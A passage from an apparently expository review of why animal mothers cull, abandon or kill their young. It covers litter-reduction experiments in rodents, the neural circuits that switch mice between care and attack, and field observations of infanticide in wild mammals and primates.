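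In mice the response to extra pups is less regular. Ronald Gandelman and Neal Simon reported in 1978 that mothers with large litters killed pups spontaneously. But in *Limits to sustained energy intake XXV*, Swiss mice given litters of six or nine at birth still had an average of 5.8 and 8.8 pups on day 17. Pups in the litters of nine were smaller, at 9.3 grams each compared with 11.9 in the litters of six. In earlier experiments cited in *Limits to sustained energy intake XV*, mice at the peak of nursing did not eat more or make more milk when they had extra pups or had to run for their food. If a mother's milk supply is fixed, every added pup takes milk from its siblings, as the theory assumes. The Swiss mice show that a mother may give each pup less milk without culling any, at least when the litter is only moderately large.

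A mother can run short of milk even when she has enough food. Ohrnberger, Monclús and colleagues (2016), in *Ambient temperature affects postnatal litter size reduction in golden hamsters*, kept nursing mothers at 5, 22 or 30 °C. On average 37.7 per cent of each litter disappeared, rising to 63.5 per cent at 30 °C. Making milk generates heat, which a mother in a warm room has trouble losing. Mothers at 30 °C took in 290 kilojoules a day, less than half the intake of mothers at 5 °C, and their pups grew more slowly. The extra deaths came on days 7 to 12, close to the peak demand for milk, whereas most of Day's hamsters lost their pups earlier. Those earlier losses could be a response to the number of pups before milk runs short, while losses near the peak seem more likely to happen because the mother cannot make enough milk.

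### Which young die

Day's hamsters apparently ate pups at random. She found no sign that they picked the young with the worst prospects, which one might expect if mothers cull to save the litter. This is a problem for the idea that culling removes defective young, but less of a problem for the idea that it regulates their number. If newborn hamsters differ little in how much they would gain from care, a mother loses little by eating them at random.

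Some evidence suggests that hungry mothers select by sex. Wilsterman and colleagues cite sex-selective culling in hamsters and wood rats. The best-known case is a 1981 report by the biologist Polley McClure that underfed wood rat mothers lost more sons than daughters. The usual explanation comes from Trivers and the mathematician Dan Willard, who argued that an underfed son often grows into a male that fails to win mates, while an underfed daughter will usually still breed. However, sons may also die more often because they grow faster and need more milk, so an experimenter has to see the mother treat sons and daughters differently to show that she is selecting.

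Evidence that mothers select pups by size is weaker. In the study of underfed house mice, the researchers inferred that mothers had probably killed some of the smaller pups. They saw pups lying alone outside the nest and bodies partly or wholly eaten, but they never saw a mother kill a pup.

### Killed or already dead

That gap affects much of the research on rodents. Stanford Medicine's guide to mouse behaviour separates active cannibalism, in which the animal kills the pup it eats, from passive cannibalism, in which the pup is already dead. The guide warns against inferring infanticide from dead or half-eaten pups unless somebody saw the killing, which few people do. *Do Laboratory Mouse Females that Lose Their Litters Behave Differently around Parturition?* points out that newborns are tiny and hidden in the nest, mothers often eat the dead, and laboratories usually leave mothers undisturbed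 around the birth. The same researchers had earlier found that 32 per cent of litters in one common strain of mice, and 20 per cent in another, died out before weaning.

*Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment that compared continuous filming with daily inspection. Filming revealed litters 35 per cent larger and twice as many deaths, because mothers had eaten some pups before anyone counted them. Among mouse mothers housed alone with their young, 171 of 472 pups died within four days, and the mothers ate about a fifth of the dead. Whenever the film showed a pup before it was eaten, the mother had not killed it. In cages that also held the father and a second female, females killed some pups, but these killings made up less than 9 per cent of deaths, and the second female did most of the killing.

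Weber, Algers and colleagues (2013), in *Pup mortality in laboratory mice*, studied recordings of females that had lost their whole litter, because mothers who kill might be concentrated in this group. According to d'Isa and colleagues, video of such mothers, housed alone, showed no infanticide.

Examining the bodies can help where filming fails. D'Isa and colleagues report that in one series of 324 dead mouse pups, 22 per cent were stillborn, judging by the lungs and other signs. Of those born alive, 97 per cent had no milk in their stomachs. Skin wounds were a poor guide to killing, since 19 per cent of the stillborn pups had them, compared with 25 per cent of the liveborn. Internal bleeding is better evidence that a pup was alive when injured, and only 6 per cent of the liveborn pups had it.

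Given these results, we can't assume that missing pups were killed in any experiment that only counts pups at intervals, including those with striped hamsters and with golden hamsters exposed to heat. Ohrnberger and colleagues say they could not tell whether missing pups had been killed. Still, an empty stomach doesn't show whether the pup was too weak to suck or the mother would not let it. A mother can also withdraw care without killing, and a camera that records only attacks will miss this.

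Filming litters from birth and examining the bodies can distinguish killing from scavenging. To find out whether a neglected pup could have lived, an experimenter could move it to another mother with plenty of milk. To test whether culling benefits the mother, the experimenter would have to remove pups from randomly chosen hungry mothers, then compare the surviving pups and the mothers' next litters with those of hungry mothers whose litters stayed whole. Counting pups at weaning is much easier, which is probably why so many studies do only that.

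### Stress and captivity

The older explanation for why mothers eat their young is that something has gone wrong. Schutt gives the familiar version in *Cannibalism*, a 2017 article for general readers, where a golden hamster eats her brood in response to stress. Day noted that earlier writers had blamed disturbance after the birth without testing this. Her experiments showed that hamsters ate pups even without the stresses these writers had proposed. All her hamsters lived in cages, so the experiments could not show whether captivity itself was to blame.

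Mothers that kill some of their young often still care for the rest, which one would not expect if the killing came from a general breakdown of maternal behaviour. *The mother-litter relationship in developmental rat studies* reports cannibalism in 0 to 33 per cent of litters, depending on how the experimenters had treated the rats, and most of these mothers looked after their remaining pups well. Day's hamsters likewise went on to rear a steady number of pups.

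Other cases do look like breakdown rather than a mother adjusting her litter to the number she can feed. d'Isa and colleagues describe European hamsters that ate a diet based on maize, which is poor in usable vitamin B3. The mothers gave birth outside the nest, left the pups scattered, then put them on top of their hoard of maize and ate them. Fewer than 5 per cent of the pups survived to 30 days, compared with about 80 per cent on a wheat-based diet with similar amounts of protein, fat and carbohydrate. When the researchers added vitamin B3 to the maize diet, the mothers stopped killing their pups and cared for them normally.

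Housing also affects whether litters survive. In *Social environment as a cause of litter loss in laboratory mouse*, researchers kept mothers alone or in trios of two females and a male. Losses were highest in trios that already had another litter in the cage, where half of the new litters lost every pup. A wild female can nest away from others, and d'Isa and colleagues found very few reports of wild rodents killing their own young. They conclude that parental infanticide in laboratories, where food is plentiful and the temperature steady, is probably maladaptive.

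A stress response can also be adaptive, though. Cold, crowding and hunger cause stress, but they are also signs that a litter has poor prospects, so selection could have favoured mothers that give less care when stressed. The strongest experimental evidence for culling comes from Day's golden hamsters, whose response depended on the number of pups. In laboratory mice, most pups that disappear have probably died from causes other than culling.

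### Beetles and fish

Culling is much clearer in burying beetles. A pair buries the body of a small bird or mammal, and the female lays eggs in the soil nearby. The larvae crawl to the carcass, where the parents feed them partly digested flesh. Often more larvae arrive than the carcass can feed, and the parents eat some of them, mostly within about a day of hatching. John Bartlett described this in 1987 in the European species *Nicrophorus vespilloides*. Larger carcasses end up with larger broods. The beetles produce surplus young and then reduce the brood, much as Lack proposed. Because the carcass is the whole food supply, an experimenter can measure the food by weighing it at the start, which is far harder to do with a nursing rodent's milk.

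Biologists have studied filial cannibalism, in which parents eat their own eggs or young, most closely in fish. The parent is usually the father, who guards eggs in a nest and has little chance to feed while doing so. Sievert Rohwer proposed in 1978 that a male eats some of the eggs to stay fit enough to guard the rest and breed again. If males eat eggs for energy, well-fed males should eat fewer. Experiments with extra food have given mixed results, so energy cannot be the whole explanation.

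A second explanation is that parents remove poor young, or those that need the most care. In 2008, Hope Klug and Kai Lindström tested whether male sand gobies eat eggs selectively by letting each male spawn with two females in turn. The males preferred to eat the larger eggs of the second female. These eggs took longer to hatch, so a male that ate them might finish guarding sooner and be free to mate again.

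The third account explains why some fathers eat every egg. Guarding a nest takes about as much effort for a hundred eggs as for a thousand. Suppose guarding leaves a male with 200 fewer surviving young from later broods. He gains by guarding if 1,000 of his eggs would hatch, even if he eats 50 of them, but if only 150 would hatch, he does better to eat them all and start again. Whole-clutch cannibalism should therefore be most common among small clutches, as it is in several species.

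Some biologists have applied the same reasoning to mammals. *High laboratory mouse pre-weaning mortality associated with litter overlap, advanced dam age* found more deaths in both small and large litters, and suggests that a small litter may be less worth a mother's investment. It also gives simpler reasons, which are that a few pups keep each other less warm and may call too little to hold their mother's attention. In one experiment with rats, a lone pup provided about a tenth of the suckling stimulation of a litter of ten, and its mother produced at most 7 per cent as much milk, less than the 10 per cent that would have been the pup's equal share in the larger litter. More than half of these lone pups gained no weight in their first five days. A lone pup can therefore starve because it suckles too little to maintain its mother's milk supply, whether or not selection ever favoured giving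 up on small litters.

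## Brain experiments: what switches mice between care and attack

The feeding experiments showed that pups had gone missing, but not what had changed in the mother. Neuroscientists study that change by recording from a female's brain cells, or switching them on and off, while she is with pups. This work can explain how an animal changes from care to attack, but not whether selection favoured the change. Most of it uses laboratory mice, and much of it uses virgin females, which may care for pups, ignore them, avoid them or kill them.

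### The preoptic area and the regions that oppose it

Many of these experiments start from the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a small region of the hypothalamus near the base of the brain. According to *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026), female rats with damage there stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, although they have no obvious trouble moving or perceiving. Later experiments in mice, marmosets and sheep gave the same result. Virgin females and males can start behaving much like mothers if experimenters stimulate the MPOA electrically or put the hormones oestradiol or prolactin into it.

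The MPOA contains several overlapping groups of cells, and caring for pups is only part of what they do. One group carries the oestradiol receptor ESR1 and becomes more active just before a female retrieves a pup. It also has a role in mating and in torpor, a state in which a mouse's body cools to save energy. A second group makes a signalling molecule called galanin. Mice care for pups less when researchers destroy these cells. When researchers activate the cells, males attack pups less and both sexes groom pups more. Jamieson and Kohl also describe recent evidence that the MPOA cells active in parenting partly overlap with those active when a mouse helps another adult.

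Other regions suppress care, including the perifornical area, also in the hypothalamus, where cells that make a peptide called urocortin-3 cause both sexes to neglect pups or attack them mildly. These cells receive signals from cells that respond to stress, which is one way stress can reduce care. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but removing a scent organ in the nose makes them stop and care for pups instead. So an animal that would normally kill a pup can still have working circuits for looking after one.

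### Two groups of cells that inhibit each other

Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, looked for the cells that make virgin females kill pups. They reasoned that separate circuits for killing and care might compete, so they tested regions connected to the MPOA. They found three that produced different kinds of negative behaviour towards pups. One was part of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), which lies close to the MPOA. Cells there that carry ESR1 became active when females attacked pups. Activating these cells produced attacks, and silencing them reduced attacks.

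The ESR1 cells in the BNST and those in the MPOA inhibit each other. If the BNST cells become slightly more active, they quieten the MPOA cells, which then inhibit the BNST cells less, so the difference grows. This mutual inhibition can turn a small change in hormones or hunger into a large change in behaviour. When a mouse becomes a mother, her MPOA cells become easier to excite and her BNST cells harder to excite, which favours care. The BNST cells, which drive attack, are still present, and Jamieson and Kohl conclude that reproductive state changes the balance between the two groups.

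Serotonin, a chemical that neurons release in many parts of the brain, also affects this balance. *Dorsal raphe serotonin neurotransmission is required for the expression of nursing behavior* (Muzerelle, Soiza-Reilly and colleagues, 2021) linked it to nursing and pup survival. *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, preprint) found that mostly separate sets of serotonin neurons supply the MPOA and the BNST, with opposite effects.

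The researchers first stopped each set of neurons from making serotonin. When the neurons that supply the MPOA couldn't make it, mothers still retrieved their pups but sniffed and groomed them less, and the pups were smaller at weaning. When the neurons that supply the BNST couldn't make it, virgins sniffed and groomed pups more than other virgins did. The researchers then gave the neurons a light-sensitive protein and activated each set with light. Activating the MPOA set made virgins sniff and groom pups about as much as mothers do. Activating the BNST set reduced mothers' sniffing and grooming to about the level of virgins, but the mothers did not attack.

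The same manipulations also changed how much females interacted with a young female intruder, not just with pups, so serotonin may partly control sociability in general. The experiment shows that a mother's brain can still produce something like a virgin's indifference to pups within minutes, but it doesn't identify a natural event that would have this effect.

### Hunger in virgin females

Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) studied such an event, a few hours without food, in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*. They used virgin females of a common laboratory strain that normally ignore pups or care for them. They put two pups, one to three days old, into each female's cage for 15 minutes and stopped the test if she attacked. About 60 per cent of the females attacked after going without food. The proportion rose with the length of the fast, levelled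 off after three hours, and fell again once the mice had been able to eat for an hour or two. Females that had cared for pups earlier in the day were as quick to attack as females that had ignored them.

Hunger does not seem to have made the mice generally irritable or anxious. Hungry females were no more likely than fed ones to attack adult mice or crickets, and they behaved normally in two standard tests of anxiety.

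They also did not seem to treat the pups as food. The hunger signal comes from AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that become more active during a fast and less active when a mouse detects food. When hungry females investigated pups, activity in these neurons rose. Ethical and legal rules prevented the researchers from testing whether the females would have eaten the pups.

To test whether AgRP neurons caused the attacks, Cao and colleagues gave the neurons an artificial receptor that a drug could switch on. Well-fed mice then ate more and attacked pups. In another group, a drug that silenced the neurons greatly reduced attacks by hungry mice. AgRP neurons send fibres to many parts of the brain, so the team used light to stimulate the fibres in one region at a time. All five well-fed mice attacked after the fibres in the MPOA were stimulated for half an hour before the pups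 arrived. Fifteen minutes of stimulation had no effect, and neither did brief pulses while a female was with the pups. Stimulating the fibres in another part of the hypothalamus made mice eat more but not attack. Eating and attacking therefore depend on at least partly different pathways from the same hunger neurons.

### Why some hungry females attack and others do not

The females that attacked were no hungrier than the rest, judging by how much they ate and their blood levels of ghrelin, a hunger hormone. They differed in the stage of their oestrous cycle, the four- or five-day reproductive cycle. Among hungry females, 32 per cent attacked in oestrus, the fertile stage, and 70 per cent in metestrus, the stage just after it.

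More females attacked when progesterone was high relative to oestradiol. The ratio between the two hormones partly accounted for the pattern, but neither hormone did alone. The ratio poorly predicted what any one mouse would do, since the fitted curve had an R² of only 0.07. The team got better evidence by deleting the receptors for these hormones.

| Receptor deleted from the MPOA | Expected to attack when hungry, with receptors intact | Attacked when hungry |
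|---|---|---|
| Oestradiol receptor (ESR1) | 40% | 100% |
| Progesterone receptor | 53% | 23% |

The expected figures differ because the two groups of mice were at different stages of the cycle. Deleting either receptor from the region that contains the AgRP neurons made no difference, so the MPOA seems to be where the hormones act. Hormones affected how likely a hungry female was to attack, but no mouse with a deletion attacked before it went hungry.

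Cao and colleagues traced both influences to HCN channels, pores in a neuron's membrane that help to keep it ready to fire. The effect builds up in three steps:

1. The ratio of progesterone to oestradiol affects how many HCN channels the MPOA neurons have. They have many in oestrus and fewer in metestrus.
2. During a fast, AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y in the MPOA, which inhibits the channels that are there.
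3. In oestrus, enough channels keep working for the neurons to remain excitable. In metestrus too few do, the neurons become quiet, and the female is likely to attack.

Several experiments support this account. In brain slices from females that had attacked, twice the usual proportion of MPOA neurons were silent. Adding neuropeptide Y to slices from well-fed mice partly reproduced this. Blocking HCN channels with a drug in the MPOA of four well-fed females induced attacks without affecting how much they ate. Reducing neuropeptide Y in the fibres that reach the MPOA made hungry females take longer to attack, but many still attacked. The researchers may not have removed enough of the peptide, or hunger may also act in another way.

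The account also simplifies what happens in the MPOA during an attack. Earlier recordings, which added together the activity of many cells, had suggested that the area was nearly silent. Cao and colleagues recorded single cells through a miniature microscope on the female's head and found that some became more active and others less, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the total. The overall pattern lasted from the first attack to the end of the test. The more the cells' baseline activity fell, the sooner the next attack came, so attacking may make further attacks more likely.

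### Virgins with other females' pups

The females in these experiments were virgins that lived alone, and the pups belonged to others, so the results don't show that hunger makes a mother kill her own young. The theory of conditional care concerns a parent that gives up one offspring to save resources for the rest. A virgin that attacks another female's pup has no offspring and saves no milk. If selection favoured such attacks, the benefit was more likely food or less competition, the first two of Hrdy and Hausfater's classes.

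Cao and colleagues suggest that the switch may help animals adapt when food is scarce. But three hours without food is more like a missed meal than a famine, and is a poor guide to how much food will be available in the coming weeks. The response could also be a side effect of hunger acting on cells that serve several purposes. We can't tell which explanation is right from a laboratory experiment on the mechanism.

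Michael Krashes's group at the US National Institutes of Health studied mothers as well as virgins in *A Hypothalamic Circuit that Modulates Feeding and Parenting Behaviors* (Alcantara, Li and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Females chose between food on one side and pups with nesting material on the other. Hungry mothers still put the pups before the food, but they spent less time on care than fed mothers did, and hunger disrupted the usual order of their actions.

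The group also found that AgRP neurons directly inhibit MPOA cells that carry a receptor called BRS3. Activating this connection shifted females from parenting towards feeding. Cao and colleagues found little sign that such direct inhibition is widespread in the MPOA, and attribute the attacks to neuropeptide Y, which acts more slowly. Both groups could be right if the direct connections reach only some MPOA cells.

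Hunger therefore does affect a nursing mother's parenting circuits. Jamieson and Kohl describe a second route, through the dorsal raphe, one source of the brain's serotonin. Fasting increases the action of neuropeptide Y there, which helps suppress maternal care. In these experiments hungry mothers gave less care, but the researchers did not find the switch to attack that Cao and colleagues saw in virgin mice.

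### How experience and motherhood make care more stable

Virgin females that meet pups repeatedly over several days usually begin to retrieve and groom them, which researchers call sensitisation. According to a review by Jamieson and Kohl, food deprivation does not make sensitised virgins attack. Kohl also led the hunger experiments, so the review is not an independent check on them, but this result limits his own group's main finding. The females in those experiments had met pups only once before, in a short test earlier the same day, so one meeting is evidently not enough to prevent attacks when they are hungry.

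Researchers don't know how sensitisation blocks the effect of hunger. Sensitisation doesn't require hormones from the ovaries or the pituitary gland, since females without these glands also become sensitised. The change can last for weeks or months. Two of its effects on the brain suggest an explanation. Virgins with no experience of pups find pups' distress calls unpleasant, and sensitisation weakens the pathways that carry this aversion. It also makes pups rewarding, so a female that retrieves them repeatedly learns to approach them. Dopamine neurons, which help animals learn to repeat what has gone well, fire strongly when a female touches a pup. If experimenters silence these neurons during the contact, she is worse at retrieving pups afterwards.

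Motherhood adds changes that do depend on hormones. During pregnancy, oestradiol makes the galanin cells of the MPOA more excitable, and progesterone causes them to grow new connections. After birth, prolactin acts on the MPOA directly. Mice without prolactin receptors there still produce milk but do not care for their pups. The preprint *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (Logeman, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of nearby cells that is active only in nursing mothers and boosts care by acting on the preoptic area. Stimulating these cells made virgin mice more caring.

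Pregnancy alone may not provide the protection. Cao and colleagues tested hungry females in the middle and near the end of pregnancy, and the proportions that attacked were close to those predicted from the hormone ratio in virgins. Yet by late pregnancy, fed females already care for pups about as well as mothers do. This suggests that the protection comes later, from birth, nursing or contact with pups, though the two groups contained only 9 and 12 mice.

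Mothers' care also holds up well under stress. Jamieson and Kohl report that mouse mothers kept caring for their pups despite prolonged stress around the time of birth or doses of the stress hormone corticosterone. When threatened, mothers tend to run to an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing. But the same review cites studies in which stressed female rats and mice retrieved, groomed and nursed pups less, and in extreme cases attacked them. In virgin rats, a stress hormone delivered to the brain suppresses care and at high doses leads them to kill pups. Earlier experience with pups shortens the suppression and prevents the killing.

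One possible explanation is that experience and motherhood raise a female's baseline tendency to care, which hunger and stress then lower. Suppose, using invented figures, that a virgin's baseline is 100, hunger subtracts 40, and a female attacks below 70. A hungry virgin drops to 60 and attacks. If motherhood raises the baseline to 150, a hungry mother drops to 110, so she gives less care than before but does not attack. That matches what Krashes's group saw. If so, her care is still conditional, because a harsher shortage could bring her below 70. House mouse mothers that had to work hard for food did kill pups in Perrigo's experiments, but those experiments could not show whether the same brain cells were responsible.

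Alternatively, experience might stop the hunger signal from affecting the circuit that produces attacks. A longer fast would then reduce care without leading to an attack. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by depriving sensitised virgins of food for longer, or by stimulating the AgRP fibres in their MPOA for the half hour that made every inexperienced female attack. The distinction also matters to anyone who hopes to build something like parental care into a machine.

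## Field studies: abandonment and infanticide among wild mammals

In many mammal species females kill infants, but most of the known victims are other females' young. Lukas and Huchard (2019), in *The evolution of infanticide by females in mammals*, collected published reports on 289 species from 14 orders. They compared the species in which females had killed young with those that had no such reports, then read accounts of individual attacks to find out what the killers stood to gain. Related species often share habits inherited from a common ancestor, so a comparison like this has to account for ancestry to avoid treating each species as independent evidence. Vanderheyden, Chaignon and colleagues (2025), in *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free-Ranging Dog*, report that females had killed young in 89 of the 289 species, or 31 per cent.

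Max Planck Society's *Infanticide by mammalian mothers* (2019), a summary of the study, describes mothers that kill their competitors' offspring rather than their own. Killing was more common where females breed in groups and where they produce many young in intense bursts. The killers were usually pregnant or had dependent young. By killing a neighbour's young, a territorial female may drive the neighbour out and take over her burrow. On a crowded breeding ground, a female may kill other females' young to stop them from stealing her milk. Where group members share the care, fewer infants mean more help for the killer's own young, and in stable groups she may remove future rivals for rank.

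In group-living species, living among relatives did not clearly protect infants. Females were as likely to kill when they lived with close relatives as with unrelated females, and some killed their grandchildren or nieces. Hamilton's rule allows for this. A female's relatedness is 1/2 to her own offspring and 1/4 to a grandchild, so killing a grandchild that would have survived benefits her genes if it gives her, on average, more than half an extra surviving offspring of her own.

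The 31 per cent is a share of species, and a species counts even if observers have seen only one killing, so the figure doesn't measure how many infants die this way. Killings are also easier to see where females live together, which may explain part of the link with group living. The figure isn't evidence that mothers withdraw care, because Vanderheyden and colleagues define infanticide as an act by non-parents.

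### Mothers that give up their own young

Biologists know much less about wild mothers that desert or kill their own young. Wilsterman and colleagues note that it is less clear how much killing by mothers reduces litter size in species other than hamsters and wood rats. Most of the evidence comes from scattered reports, and each has more than one possible explanation.

Hrdy described underweight prairie dogs that abandon their litters at birth, which fits the prediction that hungry mothers withdraw care more often. But a very thin mother may have no milk to give. Neighbours may also be responsible for a lost litter. According to *Social competition and selection in males and females*, female black-tailed prairie dogs commonly kill the young in nearby burrows, even those of close relatives. Because prairie dogs nest underground, an observer can't easily tell whether a mother left before or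 after her pups died.

Free-ranging dogs are easier to watch. Vanderheyden and colleagues cite a study by Pal of 205 pups. One mother killed and ate two of her own, about 1 per cent of the total, and both were already ill and dying. Adult dogs killed eight more pups from other groups. The mother's behaviour fits the theory, which predicts that she would stop investing in pups her care could do little to save. But the pups would probably have died anyway, and she may just have been hungry.

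*Reproductive failure, possible maternal infanticide, and cannibalism in wild moustached tamarins* (Culot, Lledo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2011) cites a 1980 report that grizzly bears sometimes reject their young. A bear might gain by deserting a single cub for the same reason that a fish might gain by eating a small clutch. In an invented example, a litter of any size takes three years to raise and each cub has a 0.6 chance of surviving. A mother who stays with one cub averages 0.2 survivors a year. If she deserts it, loses a year and then raises two cubs, she averages 1.2 survivors over four years, or 0.3 a year. But a single cub may also be the last of a litter that was already failing, and an observer who finds it alone may not know whether its mother deserted it or died.

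Giant pandas often bear twins but usually raise only one. The mother may be favouring the twin with better prospects, or she may be unable to hold and nurse two helpless newborns at once.

Marsupials also lose young in ways that can look like abandonment. A kangaroo fleeing a predator may lose a joey from her pouch, and joeys die in long droughts. Many kangaroos and wallabies carry a dormant embryo that resumes growing when the joey in the pouch stops sucking, so losing a young joey delays the mother's reproduction relatively little. This doesn't show that she sheds the joey to save herself, because the pouch may open by accident during a chase, and a mother in a drought may run out of milk. Researchers could test for shedding by checking whether mothers with a dormant embryo lose joeys more readily than similar mothers without one.

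### Monkeys and apes

Researchers have watched wild monkeys and apes for many thousands of hours and reported very few cases of mothers abandoning or deliberately injuring their infants. In 2001 Hrdy knew of no mother that had deliberately injured her infant, and she described abandonment as extremely rare except among humans and the marmoset and tamarin family. Old World monkeys and apes have long pregnancies that usually produce a single infant. Hrdy writes that if the infant can cling to its mother's fur and find her breast, the mother becomes attached and carries it from then on. First-time mothers are often incompetent, but Hrdy distinguished this from deliberate injury.

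Her statement about injury no longer holds. A report from 2000 had already described an exception, a wild saddleback tamarin that killed her infant. A report of a titi monkey followed in 2008, and Culot and colleagues added a possible third case, a moustached tamarin in the Peruvian Amazon. Titi monkeys do not belong to the marmoset and tamarin family and usually have one infant at a time, although the father does much of the carrying.

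The moustached tamarin, called F-1, had borne three sets of twins while four or five adult and subadult males lived in her group, and only one infant had disappeared. When she had twins again in 2007, the group had three adult males. One infant fell from the trees repeatedly in one morning, apparently because it could not grip. A male kept trying to pick it up after the rest of the group had left. The infant died, and its twin later disappeared.

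F-1 gave birth to another pair of twins in February 2008, when only two adult males remained. The next morning the researchers saw her biting and eating her son's head. They didn't know for certain whether he was alive when she began, but they had not heard the calls that usually follow a fall or a predator's attack. An examination of his body found no disease. Nobody saw the other twin again.

Culot and colleagues think that F-1 probably stopped investing in infants that had little chance of surviving with so few helpers. Her daughter was also pregnant and gave birth a month later, which would have increased the demand for help. However, the researchers noticed that F-1's nipples lacked the swelling expected after a birth, so she may have had no milk.

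*Maternal cannibalism in two populations of wild chimpanzees* (Fedurek, Tkaczynski and colleagues, 2019) reported mothers eating their own infants. A mother that eats her infant has not necessarily killed it, since the filmed laboratory mice ate pups that were already dead.

How rare the behaviour seems also depends on what researchers call it. Albert, Schiel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 238 publications on 87 species in *Revisiting Infanticide in Non-Human Primates*. The original researchers had used the word "infanticide" for 135 killings by males and 53 by females. They had classified another 30 deaths caused by females as "abuse" and 42 as "neglect", but had used neither label for males. When Albert and colleagues combined all these cases with deaths after females had taken or mishandled others' infants, the total for females rose to 137 and the difference between the sexes disappeared.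 The paper gives two slightly different totals for males, both close to 137.

These numbers don't show how often wild mothers kill their young, because the review combines wild animals with captive ones, and mothers with other females. Some of the work it cites concerns captive macaques. But its definition of neglect, a complete end to parental care that leads to the infant's death, is directly relevant to conditional care. A search limited to the word "infanticide" could miss a mother that let her infant starve.

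The later reports weaken Hrdy's claim, but the contrast she described remains. Of the three wild cases that Culot and colleagues list, two were in tamarins and none was in an Old World monkey or an ape.

### Mothers that depend on helpers

Hrdy explains the contrast by how much a mother can do alone. Most monkey and ape mothers can feed and carry a single infant themselves, so a shortage of helpers changes its prospects relatively little. Tamarin mothers cannot raise their heavy twins alone, so selection could have favoured mothers that commit to their infants more readily when helpers are present. Hrdy extends this to human mothers, and argues in *Mothers and Others*, published in Natural History, that help with children allowed our ancestors to have demanding, slow-growing infants at shorter intervals. She writes that only the other cooperative breeders come close to humans in how often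 mothers abandon infants at birth.

Infant survival in the wild fits the first part of this argument. Culot and colleagues analysed records of 40 infants from three groups of moustached tamarins.

| Group when the infant was born | Infants | Alive at three months |
|---|---|---|
| One or two male helpers | 12 | 5 (42%) |
| Three or more male helpers | 28 | 21 (75%) |
| One breeding female | 30 | 24 (80%) |
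| Two breeding females | 10 | 2 (20%) |

Studies of several other marmosets and tamarins have also found that more infants survive in groups with more adult males, according to *Life in a harsh environment*. But the 40 infants were not independent cases, because many were twins and some had the same mother. In F-1's group, the number of males fell during the same period that a second female began breeding, so their effects are hard to separate. Groups with many males may also live in better territories.

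Even if helpers keep infants alive, it doesn't follow that mothers abandon infants because they lack help. The best evidence for that is still the captive colony of cotton-top tamarins, where mothers abandoned infants far more often when no older offspring helped. They did so within 72 hours of birth, before they had given them much milk. However, mothers with older offspring had raised young before, while many of those without helpers may have been first-time mothers, so inexperience could explain some of the difference. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing equally experienced mothers whose older offspring had either stayed or left.

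A mother with helpers may also provide less of the care herself. Fite, Patera and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Opportunistic mothers* that female marmosets reduce their investment "when they have to, and when they can". A mother that lets others carry her infants may do less while the infants receive as much care as before. Hrdy's account concerns whether a mother commits to an infant at all, so a study that measures only how long she carries it could seem to contradict the account when it doesn't.

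It is also unclear how much a tamarin mother gains by ending care. She would not conceive much sooner, because nursing hardly delays ovulation in marmosets and tamarins, and some ovulate again 12 to 32 days after giving birth. Any gain would have to come mainly from saving her own energy or leaving more help for other infants.

Competition between females also makes infant losses harder to interpret. Of the ten infanticides by females that Culot and colleagues list for wild marmosets and tamarins, females other than the mother committed seven, and five of those killers were pregnant. A shortage of helpers might make a mother more likely to give up her infant, and might also make another female more likely to kill it. If the infant disappears, observers can't tell which happened.

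The comparison with humans has a similar difficulty. Marmosets and tamarins differ from most other monkeys in their need for helpers, but also in body size, having twins and how soon they can conceive again. Any of these differences might affect how readily mothers abandon infants. Wild dogs and meerkats also depend on helpers, so researchers could test Hrdy's explanation by checking whether mothers in those species abandon their young more often when help is scarce.

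### Deaths that nobody sees

Most accounts of infanticide depend on inference about how the infant died. Lowe, Hobaiter and colleagues (2019), in *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees*, examined 24 years of records from one community in Uganda and found 33 attacks on 30 infants. They counted a killing as definite only if somebody had seen the death, the fatal wound or the infant's permanent separation from its mother. Eleven attacks met this standard. Four more killings were "almost certain" and nine were "suspected". The infants survived the other nine attacks.

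Researchers at the site often stop collecting routine data to investigate unusual noise among the chimpanzees. That helps them find violent attacks, but they may not notice a mother that stops feeding her infant. Two thirds of the victims of known age were less than a week old, and some females in this community rarely come into view, so researchers may miss both births and early deaths.

Assumptions about likely killers affect the records too. Knott, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*, found that researchers had observed 51 per cent of reported infanticides by male apes and inferred the rest. Researchers inferred a killing when a healthy infant disappeared around the time of an encounter with a potentially dangerous male. This is reasonable in species where males are known to kill, but researchers could mistake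 a mother's desertion for a killing by the male.

In their study of dogs in Morocco, Vanderheyden and colleagues ruled out infanticide when pups disappeared one at a time. That rule makes sense for finding attacks by outsiders, which may destroy a litter at once, but it would miss a mother that gradually reduced her own litter. They also found out about three litters culled by a local resident only because the resident told them.

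When researchers see no cases of the behaviour, they can put an upper limit on how common it is, but that limit may be high. If mothers killed their infants after 3 per cent of births, researchers who watched 100 births closely enough to catch every killing would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. If they noticed only a third of killings, they would have the same chance of seeing none at a true rate of 9 per cent.

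Poor visibility alone probably doesn't explain the contrast between primates and animals that raise litters in burrows. Most monkey and ape mothers carry their infants in the open for months, so observers are more likely to notice if one deserts a healthy infant. The scarcity of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that these mothers rarely abandon an infant once they have begun to carry it. It is weaker evidence about the first hours after birth, which researchers often miss.

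## Long-term studies: do mothers give more as they age?

Observers seldom see a wild mother give up her young, but they can follow marked females for years and record how often each one breeds, how long she nurses and how many of her young survive. These records can test the prediction that older mothers persist more in caring for their young than younger mothers do.

### What a mother still has to lose

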